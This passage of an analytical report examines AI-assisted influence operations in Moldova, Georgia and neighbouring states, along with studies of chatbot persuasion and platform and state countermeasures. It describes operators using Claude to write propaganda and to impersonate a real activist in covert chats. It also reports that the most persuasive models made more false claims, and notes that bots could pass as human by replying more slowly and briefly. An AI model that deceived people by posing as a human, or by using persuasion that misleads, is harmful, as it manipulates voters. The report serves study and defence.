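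This study is the closest thing to field evidence on AI propaganda, but only its evidence on production comes from the field. The survey participants were paid to read, and the study does not show how real visitors reacted. A test with 880 people could also miss a modest difference between the two kinds of article. The researchers acknowledge that something else may have changed inside the operation at the same time. A bigger budget, for example, could also have raised output.

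A case from Moldova also suggests that AI helps propagandists produce more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, which appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the site of the state news agency RIA Novosti. The same person spread invented claims about Sandu before the 2025 election. This case provides the strongest grade of evidence of AI use. Anthropic thinks such workflows let one employee do the work of a team, but the one Telegram post it matched exactly to Claude's output had only about 2,000 views.

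### Persuasion by conversation

In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* published two large studies of chatbots that argue with people instead of writing articles for them.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

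A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's views by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

Three findings bear on covert operations. First, tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average, and never more than one. On this evidence, the personal profiles in GoLaxy's plans would do little to make its arguments more persuasive, though they could still help operators choose whom to approach and when.

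Second, operators don't need the best commercial models. The researchers took a version of Llama 3.1 small enough to run on a laptop, had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Dougan's CopyCop network already runs models based on Llama 3. But the researchers trained the second model on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured people's opinions, and a Russian contractor would have trouble collecting similar data.

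Third, the most persuasive models made more false claims. Of eight strategies, giving the person a lot of facts and evidence worked best, better than telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. GPT-4o got 62 percent of its claims right when it used this strategy and 78 percent when it used others. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and almost 30 percent were inaccurate.

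The false claims do not seem to have made the model persuasive. When the researchers told a model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. An operation could therefore persuade people without lying. AIhub reports that David Rand, a senior author of both studies, points out that arguments made only of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

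Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, report that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive to Americans than a generic one. The British study had similar results for tailoring but found that conversation helped. It is probably the better guide on conversation, because its sample is large enough to detect a three-point gain that a smaller study might miss.

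### Poland's 2025 election

The *Nature* study, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, tested chatbots on voters during real campaigns. In the United States, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Gizmodo. After about six minutes, the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point preference scale. AEI puts this at about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. About a third of the shift remained some weeks later, according to PsyPost.

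The Polish experiment is the closest of these to Moldova and the Baltic states. In the two weeks before the presidential election of May 2025, more than 2,100 Poles talked to a chatbot that supported either Rafał Trzaskowski of the centrist Civic Coalition or Karol Nawrocki, backed by the right-wing Law and Justice party. Science in Poland reports that the effect was nearly three times as large as in the United States. That would be about 11 points if the comparison is with the figure for Trump voters. The effect in Canada was similarly large.

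When the researchers stopped the model from using facts, the effect in Poland fell by 78 percent. Czarnek told Polskie Radio that this showed how much AI persuasion depends on factual information. This dependence also creates a difficulty for an operator in a small country, because a model that knows less about Moldovan farm subsidies than about American taxes would have fewer true facts to use and might fill the gap with false ones. In a comment on the study quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in what the models know and spread "uneven inaccuracies", even when the models are told to be truthful.

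These were changes in stated preference, and nobody checked how the participants voted. A person who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale from Trump to Harris would probably still vote for Trump.

### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence from 2026 compares AI with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. Most were about one of ten British policy questions. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human debaters chose the issues, had weeks to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

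| Who argued | Average shift towards their position |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 points |
| The best 87 people from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 points |
| 43 of these debaters, after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

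The models were more persuasive than the debaters because they said more. They sent 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did as well as the coached debaters.

This limits what a covert operation could gain. A supposed housewife in Chișinău who answers within a second, at length and with a dozen statistics, reveals herself to be a machine. To pass for a person, the model has to slow down and write less, as it did in the restricted version, which participants rated as more human. It then loses its advantage over experts, but it is still as persuasive as a coached champion debater and can talk to any number of people at once.

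Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The number of false claims a persuader made had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied.

But the effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, Claude persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. Four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. An operator who wants votes would therefore do best to start the conversations in the last weeks before an election.

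### Cloned voices

The tests described so far used text, but several operations in Moldova, Armenia and Taiwan used AI voices. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports how persuasive the model's voice was. Voice conversations with the model changed opinions only 65 percent as much as conversations with a person, and recorded AI clips did no better than human ones. A week later, both effects were close to zero. Newer models' voices may do better.

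This experiment tested how persuasively a voice could deliver an argument. The makers of the Taiwanese recording of Terry Gou and the dubbed videos of Moldova's government spokesman instead wanted listeners to believe that a particular person had said something, and the words needed no persuasive force beyond the speaker's name. To test that, researchers would have to use the voice of someone the listeners know and ask them later what they think that person said.

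### Why the effects may shrink outside the laboratory

These experiments differ from real propaganda most in how much attention people give the material. Researchers paid people to talk about politics for nine or fourteen minutes, whereas most people who see a Storm-1516 post scroll past it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) call this a critical bottleneck, since the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best are also the hardest to get people into.

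About 5,300 switched votes would have reversed Moldova's 2024 referendum. If the 3.9-point shift in preference in the American experiment meant that 3.9 percent of the people who chatted changed their vote, which is probably generous, an operator would have needed roughly 135,000 conversations, or one for every eleven voters. At the Polish effect of about 11 points, it would have needed about 48,000. The first figure is close to the 130,000 voters in that year's bribery scheme. AI makes these conversations cheap for the operator, but each voter still has to spend six minutes talking to a stranger, and the people who took money had a much stronger reason to listen.

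Most experiments also present only one side's arguments. In a real campaign, a voter who hears a good argument against the EU soon hears one for it, from a party, a newspaper or a relative. Partly for this reason, political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one point, an estimate from Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. An effect that lasts a month in a survey might fade within a week when voters also hear opposing arguments.

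The real effect could also be larger, because participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have put them on their guard. But this may matter less than it seems, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

Most of the experiments also measured the effect of a single article or conversation, while campaigns repeat their messages. People tend to find a claim truer after seeing it several times (the illusory truth effect). *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes how operators have exploited this by posting the same message repeatedly, known as "CopyPasta", and raises the possibility that AI could reword each copy. The comment bots in Moldova's Telegram channels did almost exactly this. Their repetition could therefore have had an effect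 that no experiment with a single article would detect, though mostly on people who already disliked Sandu.

### Whether any operation holds such conversations

The low engagement in most of the cases from Moldova to Taiwan is evidence only about mass posting. A private conversation needs only one person who answers, not followers, a recommendation from X's algorithm or a newspaper that repeats the story. An operation that talked to 10,000 voters one at a time would produce no view counts.

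At least one operation has worked this way. In the same September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a network linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group in exile. Its members had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy the activist's style. They then connected the model to a clone of the activist's account and had it hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, some of them inside Iran. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know the account was AI-assisted. The operators also analysed almost 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of people.

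Participants in the experiments talked to strangers, whereas the cloned account used an existing friendship. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from friends can be unusually effective, so the laboratory figures may understate what the account could do. Anthropic could see the prompts but not whether any of the contacts changed their minds. It rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which does not measure private persuasion.

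There is less evidence for the five places covered here. The search for tailored messages before Taiwan's 2026 local elections found none, but it covered only public posts. The comment bots in Moldova and Armenia replied to posts, and nobody has reported that they held private conversations with readers. If a Russian operator tried such conversations in Romanian or Armenian with a model on its own computer, the messaging service would be in the best position to notice, for instance by detecting one account messaging hundreds of strangers about the same election.

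## Laws, blocking and pressure on platforms

Governments usually have to ask social networks to close accounts, and Moldova has little leverage over them. Its rules cover only platforms with a legal presence in the country, and Meta, Google and TikTok have none, according to Just Security's *How Tech Platforms Allowed Russia Into Moldova*. Moldovan officials can report a post, but then have to wait for the platform to respond.

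### The 443 TikTok channels

In August 2025 the Moldovan police, the communications regulator and the intelligence service asked TikTok to block 443 channels with 1.2 million followers. Accounts of the response conflict. Buziashvili cites the police as saying that TikTok rejected about 95 percent of the requests. But the police themselves listed far more blocked channels in Poliția Națională's *Autoritățile intensifică acțiunile împotriva dezinformării în spațiul digital*, a press release of August 13:

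| What the channels spread | Reported | Already blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that Moldova was fighting in Ukraine | 98 | 59 |
| Smears of public figures | 128 | 53 |
| False claims about the ruling party, and incitement to hatred and violence | 97 | 43 |
| Claims that the election would be rigged | 12 | 7 |
| Claims about trafficking of Ukrainian children | 6 | 2 |
| False claims about judges, prosecutors and police | 2 | 0 |
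| Total | 343 | 164 |

The police did not explain what happened to the other 100 channels. Depending on how many of them TikTok blocked, between 40 and 63 percent of the 443 were still online. "Most" may therefore be right, but 95 percent cannot be, at least for these channels on that date. The higher figure may describe another batch of requests, or an earlier point when TikTok had refused more of them.

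TikTok blocked 60 percent of the channels that claimed Moldova had joined the war, a claim that is easy to check, but only 41 percent of those that attacked public figures. Judging such attacks means deciding whether a post is slander or criticism, so refusing to block a channel could be reasonable.

The list also mattered less than its length suggests, because its 443 channels together had 4.5 million views, about a twelfth of what the paid InfoLeaders got.

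In early September, Moldova's police signed an agreement with TikTok meant to get suspicious accounts blocked within three hours instead of three days, according to *Republic of Moldova before Elections*, a bulletin from EDMO, an EU-funded network of fact-checkers. The police chief, Viorel Cernăuțeanu, wanted faster blocking because false videos collect hundreds of thousands of views before anyone reacts. He called Meta's procedure "more cumbersome" in Moldpres' *Head of Moldova's General Police Inspectorate says each online transaction leaves traces*. He also said AI had helped make more than 80 percent of the false material on TikTok, but gave no method, so the figure is the weakest grade of evidence.

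TikTok's *How we protected the safety of our community during Moldova's parliamentary elections* (2025) reports that the company took down five networks with at least 7,593 accounts in August and September, about 17 times as many accounts as Moldova had put on its list. Between July 1 and election day, TikTok also removed more than 9,300 items for breaking its rules on elections, misinformation and AI content. It removed 91 percent of them before anyone had reported them, so reports from outsiders, including ordinary users, led to at most about 840 removals. A government that wants TikTok to act probably does better to send it evidence that accounts are working together than a list of objectionable posts.

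A year later, the arrangement was still voluntary. In Pro TV's *Republica Moldova, fără pârghii directe pentru eliminarea conținutului de pe marile platforme* (2026), Liliana Vițu, who heads StratCom Moldova, the government's centre against disinformation, says that the intelligence service reports posts to TikTok, while StratCom reports them to Meta and Google. The reported posts include material urging Moldovans to join the Russian army. Vițu said that the platforms alone decide whether to remove posts and "have no obligation" towards Moldova's information space. Telegram, where bots wrote an eighth of the comments in the channels OpenMinds studied, wants no contact with the Moldovan authorities.

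Sometimes the authorities don't ask a platform to remove content. In July 2026 a journalist found three TikTok accounts whose videos showed people tearing and trampling on the Quran. The police opened a case, but the videos stayed up, and according to the headline of Anticoruptie.md's *TikTok Is Hosting Illegal Hate Speech* (2026), nobody had requested their removal. A criminal case may take months, so a state needs someone whose job is to send a removal request on the first day.

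### How quickly removed accounts return

Operation Undercut replaced its Moldovan network on X within 24 hours of losing it, as the G7 Rapid Response Mechanism had seen it do before. This was easy partly because the accounts had hardly any audience.

Accounts with real followers have more to lose. CJI's *End of election campaign on TikTok*, by Moldova's Center for Independent Journalism, follows several that TikTok blocked in the last days of the campaign:

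- @TV6.press, which carried the programmes of Canal 5, had over 160,000 followers. The content moved to @canal5moldova, an account created on election day.
- @primulinmoldova came back as @primulinmoldova4 on September 26, two days before the vote.
- Two vloggers, Ion Ripa and "Sergiu De Moldova", lost their pages and soon returned.
- Tatiana Costa, who is close to the leader of the Moldova Mare party, lost a page too, but other accounts kept posting Costa's videos.

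Blocking did not stop the messages, as CJI concludes, but that doesn't show it achieved nothing. A channel that opens on election day is unlikely to win back 160,000 followers before the polls close. If a state mainly wants to protect one vote, blocking a channel a few days earlier may be enough, although that is also when blocking looks most like an attempt to silence opponents.

Much of the platforms' work is dealing with accounts that return after removal. In 2025, up to late October, TikTok removed more than 40,000 accounts worldwide because of links to networks it had already taken down. Advertising has the same problem, since operators can set up new advertisers cheaply and the platforms earn money from them. Just Security describes over 100 Facebook pages tied to Ilan Shor's network that apparently brought Meta more than $200,000. When Meta removed some of them, similar campaigns appeared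 under new names.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have only about six million people between them, but as EU members they can rely on the Digital Services Act (DSA), which platforms cannot easily ignore because it covers a market of 450 million people. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have special duties under the act. They must assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections, and take steps to reduce them. The European Commission supervises these companies and can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

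The Act does not make false statements illegal. National and other EU laws decide what is illegal, and the Act sets out what a platform has to do about it. Before Romania's 2025 presidential election, the country's audiovisual council, the CNA, used the national broadcasting law to act against a TikTok video by the nationalist politician George Simion, arguing that the video incited violence against election officials. A forged news report about a military exercise may not break any such law.

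Romania is also the best test of how the Act deals with influence operations. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in the polls, won the first round of the presidential election after a campaign that relied heavily on TikTok. Dragu reports that members of the European Parliament questioned TikTok about its role and were unhappy with the answers. A Spanish member accused the company of "zero self-criticism". On December 5 the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its data on the Romanian election and future EU elections, according to InfoRadar (2024), a Romanian defence ministry site. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election the next day, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok later that month.

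TikTok also has a rapid-response channel for election authorities and fact-checkers in the EU. According to InfoRadar (2025), TikTok received 11 notices about the presidential election and answered all of them, in some cases by banning accounts or hiding them in one country. Romanian authorities had complained that it answered late and then acted only inside Romania. The second complaint matters for Moldova, because most Moldovans speak Romanian and can still see videos that TikTok hides only in Romania.

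So far, the Act has done more to make platforms disclose information than to stop particular operations. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid checkmarks, its poor archive of advertisements and its refusal to give researchers access to public data. All three matter for operations like Storm-1516, whose stories have been spread by verified accounts on X. On November 6, 2026, EU regulators accused TikTok of breaking other rules of the bloc. According to Ziarul Național's *UE acuză TikTok că algoritmul său afectează sănătatea mintală a utilizatorilor* (2026), they want it to fix the "rabbit hole" effect, in which its recommendations keep drawing people into similar videos. The case concerns mental health, but more varied recommendations might also make it harder for one rumour to fill a user's feed.

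Another EU law, on political advertising, has had a quicker effect. Before it fully applied in October 2025, Meta and Google decided to stop selling political advertisements in the EU. Operators can still disguise a political advertisement, but a campaign like the one Shor's network ran openly on Facebook would now be harder to run in Latvia. Legitimate parties can no longer buy these advertisements either. Meta still sells political advertising in Georgia, where the ruling party and its allies buy most of it.

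#### AI-made content

The DSA lists labels for deceptively realistic AI images, sound and video among the steps a large platform can take to reduce risk, but it does not ban such material. The EU's AI Act requires anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, under rules that were due to apply from August 2026.

A Russian contractor who forges a Euronews report will not add a label, so in practice the platform has to recognise the fake. Even when a clip is labelled, the label can fail, as the small English one did on the Georgian clip of Salome Zourabichvili. Labels also seem to do little to make AI-written arguments less persuasive. They should help more with fakes like the dubbed videos of Moldova's spokesman, which work only if viewers believe he really said those words.

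#### Countries outside the EU

Moldova, Armenia and Georgia have no such law. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, recommends that Moldova legally require Meta, Google, TikTok and Telegram to cooperate with its authorities. Moldova's parliament could copy much of the DSA, but the country would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets there.

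A government's remaining threat is to block the whole platform. Albania, which has about as many people as Moldova, ordered a one-year block of TikTok in March 2025 after a schoolboy was killed. But a block would also cut off the government's own citizens and campaign messages. Joining the EU is probably a more realistic way for Moldova to gain leverage over the platforms, and the Russian operations are trying to prevent Moldova from joining.

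### What states can do themselves

**Blocking broadcasters and websites.** After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Moldova's parliament declared a state of emergency and gave a government commission power over the media. According to Amnesty International USA, the commission suspended the licences of 12 television channels and blocked dozens of websites. It took the first six off the air in December 2022, including TV6 and Primul în Moldova, whose names appeared on TikTok accounts that CJI tracked in 2025. After losing their licences, these brands moved to TikTok, lost their accounts there and returned with copies of those accounts.

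Television is easier to block than TikTok, so a ban can push viewers towards a platform that the state controls less. In November 2026 the Moldovan news site NewsMaker asked villagers what had replaced the banned channels. The villagers hardly watched television, got their news from TikTok and could not name a channel they trusted. A few interviews cannot show that the ban caused this, because people have also left television in countries without bans. Disinformation in Lithuania also moved to social media after the Baltic states blocked Russian television.

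Websites are even easier to replace. EDMO's *Republic of Moldava two days before the elections* (2025) reports that the authorities blocked more than 100 fake news sites just before the 2025 vote. The Russian operators had more than 250. Some sites also serve their purpose before anyone can block them, as EU Files did in less than a week. A Moldovan block has no effect on viewers abroad.

**Deepfake offences.** In 2024 Latvia made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use a deepfake to knowingly spread false, discrediting claims about a party or candidate around an election. The law could deter a local campaign team, but it would not have covered the year's biggest fake about Latvia, a clip of a Ukrainian soldier shooting NATO troops, because it named no candidate. Taiwan's 2023 election law changes let a candidate ask the police to examine a suspected deepfake, after which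 the platform has two days to take it down. That would have been too long for the fake recording of Terry Gou, which appeared on election day. TikTok has voluntarily promised the Moldovan police a three-hour limit, but no court can enforce it.

**Prosecution.** A state can prosecute an operator who lives in the country, whatever the platform decides. In June 2026 Moldovan authorities opened a war propaganda case against a 33-year-old man who ran an anonymous TikTok account with more than 57,000 followers and a name that means "I don't want to keep quiet" (Onisim, 2026, *Denumirea contului de TikTok, administratorul căruia este cercetat într-o cauză penală*).

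Sanctions freeze money and deter reputable partners, but a sanctioned outlet can easily change its name. DFRLab reported in March 2026 that Gagauznews had renamed itself Media Pulse Moldova and continued to spread material from sanctioned outlets. The Russian bank Promsvyazbank was already under sanctions when it became the channel for InfoLeaders' wages.

Moldova's Constitutional Court banned Shor's party in June 2023. When the election commission rejected several successors, some of the InfoLeaders switched to Moldova Mare. The commission excluded that party too, only days before the 2025 vote, leaving it almost no time to challenge the decision. Each step forced the organisers to start again under a less familiar name.

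None of these measures needs a large budget. Most of the cost is in staff time, court time and public trust:

| Measure | Main cost to the state | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Removal requests | Staff who can find and document accounts within hours | The platform, which may refuse |
| Digital Services Act | A national regulator, and years of waiting | The European Commission |
| Suspending broadcasters | Lawsuits, and viewers who move to TikTok | Cable companies |
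| Blocking websites | Constant searching for new sites | Internet providers |
| Deepfake offences and prosecutions | Forensic work and police time | Foreign police, if the suspect is abroad |
| Sanctions | Intelligence work to prove a link | Banks, web hosts and allied governments |
| Party bans | Doubts about the fairness of the vote | Courts that can rule within days |

Every row in the table depends on somebody outside the government. The hardest operators to reach, such as those behind Storm-1516, are in Russia and post mostly on X.

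### The free-expression objection

Laws against disinformation tend to affect whoever is easiest to reach. Moldova revised its media code in July 2025 to give the Audiovisual Council more power over "false information" and "manipulation" but, according to Just Security, defined neither term. The council can fine a licensed broadcaster for unbalanced coverage, but it can do nothing about an anonymous video watched by hundreds of thousands of people. The law therefore burdens Moldovan journalists, who may avoid difficult subjects for fear of a fine, and does not stop the operators in Moscow.

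Amnesty International's *Media Freedom in Moldova* (2025) describes undue restrictions and self-censorship. Amnesty's American section objected to "extrajudicial punitive measures", because the commission that suspended the 12 channels was not a court. The emergency was real in 2022, and the government argued that the channels were part of a Russian threat. Viewers also still had a choice, since Moldova had at least 45 television channels and around 60 radio stations in mid-2025. But neither point explains why a judge could not have reviewed the evidence, at least afterwards.

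Manipulation is also hard to separate from opinion. Some of the TikTok videos that CJI catalogued claimed that the election would be rigged, which can be checked. Others said that Moldovans need not fear Russia, or urged people to vote against PAS. These are political opinions, and a named vlogger has a right to them even if Moscow agrees. The use of AI does not make the distinction clearer. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes a group of accounts with 158,556 followers that posted such videos in spring 2026. Not all of their videos concerned protests or attacked PAS. Calling for a protest is legal, and a citizen may use AI to do it, but a hidden organiser or a set of fake people could justify removal.

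Vițu says that Moldova's StratCom concentrates on coordinated behaviour and the networks behind it. Cernăuțeanu said that the priority was to "communicate with citizens, not to sanction", and that punishment would follow only where communication failed. The principle is sound, but Vițu also described a cruder rule, under which StratCom intervenes when a message goes viral within an hour because that implies that someone paid for a network in advance. A funny or shocking video can spread just as fast without one. Fast spread is a good reason to look at a message, but a request to remove it needs evidence about the accounts spreading it.

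Georgia is the clearest example of how differently another government can use the same language. Its 2024 foreign agents law required organisations and media that got more than 20 percent of their income from abroad to register as serving a foreign power's interests. In 2025 the authorities tightened the rules on demonstrations, raised the penalties and extended powers of detention, and presented these changes as protection against foreign-backed unrest, as Buziashvili describes. The government defends the foreign agents law as simple transparency about money. But the law applies based on who funds an organisation, whether or not it deceives anyone, so it covers a fact-checker with a public European grant and misses a network of fake accounts funded from within Georgia.

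A platform can unintentionally make this worse. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would replace its fact-checking partners with notes written by users, and called fact-checkers "too politically biased". The change was about American politics. In Georgia, the pro-government channel Imedi TV put the quote beside the logos of two Georgian fact-checking organisations, one of which runs Myth Detector. The speaker of parliament, Shalva Papuashvili, then used it to defend the foreign agents law.

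Moldova's case against its opponents is far better documented than Georgia's, with evidence from bank transfers, undercover reporters and leaked files. That evidence justifies action against the people involved, but punishing "false information" without defining it is still risky. In September 2025 one poll put the Patriotic Bloc slightly ahead of PAS. If the bloc had won and formed a government, that power would have passed to a majority that regarded much of the reporting on Russian interference as false.

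## Monitoring, exposure and education: costs and evidence

A state can also find and expose influence operations, and prepare voters for them, without any power over what people publish. It has to keep paying staff to do this, but the cost is small next to what Russia may be spending. Liliana Vițu, then chair of Moldova's broadcasting regulator, estimated that Russia spent the equivalent of 2 percent of Moldova's GDP to influence the 2025 election, up from 1 percent in 2024, according to CPJ's *Moldovan media caught between democracy and Russian interference* (2025). On a GDP of roughly €17 billion, 2 percent is about €340 million. The $39 million that the authorities say Shor's organisation sent to voters in 2024 is about a fifth of Vițu's figure for that year, so her estimate either includes a lot of untraced money or is too high.

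### The state's own monitoring centre

StratCom Moldova, the centre against disinformation that Vițu now heads, may employ up to 29 people, according to Moldpres' *Moldovan President gives green light to Center for Strategic Communication*. It has never come close. *Planul de activitate al Centrului pentru Comunicare Strategică și Contracarare a Dezinformării* (2025), the centre's plan for 2026, puts the share of filled posts at 48 percent, or about 14 people, and yearly staff turnover at 30 percent. (The same table gives staff satisfaction as 100 percent.)

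Fomin reports in *Patriot Center has 11 managers and 2 staff, economist claims* that a critic counted 13 posts at the center, 11 of them managerial, with average pay of 47,710 lei a month (about €2,400). The critic put the staff budget at about 6 million lei, which would cover that pay for only ten or eleven people for a year, so some of the posts were probably empty.

The centre's budget is also modest. Rudenco reports in *Strategic Communication Center sent nearly 1,000 reports to META and Google* that it fell from 12.25 million lei to 8.47 million during 2025. The centre spent 88.4 percent of the reduced budget, or about €375,000. Donors added equipment worth about €103,000, or about a fifth of the combined total. Most of this was an information system from the EU's Partnership Mission in Moldova.

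In the second half of 2025 the centre sent platforms 113 requests covering 976 posts, accounts and advertisements, and the platforms blocked 77 percent of them. That is a higher rate than the police got from TikTok in August. But the number of blocked items doesn't show whether any voter was better informed. In its plan, the centre lists as a risk that it has poor tools for measuring its effect on public resilience.

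*Direction de l'action du Gouvernement* (Cadic and Vallet, 2025), a French Senate budget report, gives France's VIGINUM 60 staff during 2025 and €2.6 million a year for everything except salaries. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale priced a new post at €64,521. If all 60 posts cost that much, VIGINUM costs about €6.5 million a year in total, or 10 cents per French resident. Moldova pays about 16 cents per resident for a quarter of the staff, because a small country has fewer people to share the cost of the same basic team.

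France's spending on VIGINUM paid for 164 reports in about eleven months: 128 short detection notices, 32 threat analyses and 4 full studies of an operation. One of the full studies, on Storm-1516, documented 77 campaigns, and Moldova and Armenia could use it for free.

A government centre also has trouble looking neutral. Moldpres' *Patriot center to be directly subordinated to Moldova's president* reports that the opposition demanded the Moldovan centre's dissolution when members of the ruling PAS moved it under the president's direct control. France has the same problem. When Olivier Cadic asked in a Senate committee who had examined a far-right candidate's sudden rise on TikTok before the European elections, another senator called the remark scandalous. CSCCD's *Informational Threats Facing the Republic of Moldova* (2026), the Moldovan centre's annual report, describes the centre's new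 role as a "hub of operational knowledge". That is a sensible ambition for a staff of about 14 only if most of the knowledge comes from elsewhere.

### Independent researchers and fact-checkers

DFRLab's *Lessons on countering foreign manipulation from Moldova's 2025 elections* (2025) draws on a project in which more than thirty organisations monitored the campaign together and issued 22 incident alerts. An incident alert documents one case in a standard form, so that a platform or regulator can act on it without repeating the research. Alliance4Europe convenes the Counter Disinformation Network, which has more than 330 members in 20 countries and gives them a template for these alerts, access to monitoring software and a mailing list of people who can respond.

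Small teams can do useful monitoring when they share the work. Marinier and Châtelet monitored Armenia's campaign for one month, mostly with software their company had built, and found 72 Storm-1516 sites.

There is good evidence that fact-checks change beliefs. In 2021 Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood published experiments from Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain in which a fact-check lowered belief in a false claim by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still measurable two weeks later. But the researchers gave participants the fact-checks, whereas few of the people who saw the fake Euronews clip in August will have seen Euronews' correction in September.

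Chatbots can now draw on fact-checks that fill gaps in the reliable information online. Even a fact-check in Armenian or Latvian that few people read may improve the answers others get from chatbots.

Exposure can also help an operation, since the leaked reports on Storm-1516 seem to list debunks as results. It is usually better for fact-checkers not to publish a debunk while only the operation's own accounts are sharing the story. Platforms and officials can still be alerted privately.

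### Local and minority-language media

Newsrooms in Moldova cost far more than monitoring, and the country's advertising market is too weak to support them. In 2025 the European Endowment for Democracy, an independent fund set up by European governments and the EU, awarded over €2 million to 20 Moldovan media partners, an average of about €100,000 each, according to its publication *Moldova*. The money went to investigative reporting, work across languages and regional outlets in the places most exposed to Russian stories.

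No one has tested whether these grants changed what people believe. The Alliance for Securing Democracy reports that the share of Moldovans who trust Russian or Russian-language news media fell from 42.9 percent in 2021 to 27.5 percent in 2023. The invasion of Ukraine and the suspension of television channels happened in the same period, and either could explain the fall better than a few grants.

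The evidence of what local reporters can find out is better. A reporter for Ziarul de Gardă joined the InfoLeaders programme and attended its calls, which would have been impossible for someone searching public posts from abroad. There is also indirect evidence from Latvia, where chatbots rarely cited hostile state sources in Latvian, probably because local coverage is good.

#### The American withdrawal

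In early 2025 the Trump administration suspended and then ended most American foreign aid, on which many of these newsrooms depended. Some outlets in Chișinău relied on grants for up to 70 percent of their funding, according to Media Azi. The European Endowment for Democracy describes what followed:

- The television station TV8 lost €500,000, a quarter of its annual budget.
- NewsMaker laid off five people and stopped producing video. It had first hoped to get through on savings and pay cuts, with no layoffs.
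- One newsroom had opened in January 2025 on a single American grant and lost it two weeks later. Emergency money from the Endowment kept it going.

TV8's loss implies a budget of about €2 million, so the Endowment's total awards to 20 Moldovan partners that year would have funded one television station.

The losses were similar elsewhere. In *Ending U.S. International Media Assistance*, Sabet and Abbott surveyed organisations in many countries that had received American media grants. The median organisation lost about 40 percent of its yearly revenue and went from 16 employees to 10. Governments that had held back for fear of an American protest also became bolder, and the researchers think this did more harm in many countries than the lost money.

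Other donors did not fill the gap. In the same survey, 48 percent of respondents received less from other international donors in 2025, and only 22 percent received more (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Moldpres' *EU to increase allocations for Eastern Neighborhood, including Moldova* reports that the EU added €25 million for its eastern neighbours to its 2026 budget, partly to make up for the American withdrawal. The region includes six countries, among them Ukraine, and the money is not only for media.

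### Fact-checkers under Georgia's laws

Georgian fact-checkers are short of money, and the government can close them down. Poynter (2024) reported that when the first foreign agents law passed in 2024, Georgia's two members of the International Fact-Checking Network called it an existential threat. A harsher 2025 law lets the state prosecute media outlets, organisations and individuals for failing to register as foreign agents, according to CPJ's *Georgia media face fewer 'ways to survive' amid foreign funding crackdown*, and many outlets expect to close or change how they operate.

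A separate law requires government approval for foreign grants. Anyone who accepts one without approval must pay a fine of twice the grant, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Georgia*. In June 2025 parliament extended the approval rule to "technical assistance" and "knowledge sharing". Taken literally, these terms could cover a training course from Brussels or free access to another country's monitoring software, the cheapest kinds of help a small team can get.

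The authorities have used these powers. In March 2025 they froze the bank accounts of five civil society groups. In June courts ordered at least eight leading organisations to hand over large numbers of documents, some about abuse victims who had come to them for free legal help. Poynter's *IFCN condemns state pressure on fact-checkers in Georgia* reports similar demands for the personal data of partners and beneficiaries of the Media Development Foundation, which runs Myth Detector. By July 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2026) described the laws and criminal investigations as "decimating independent civil society".

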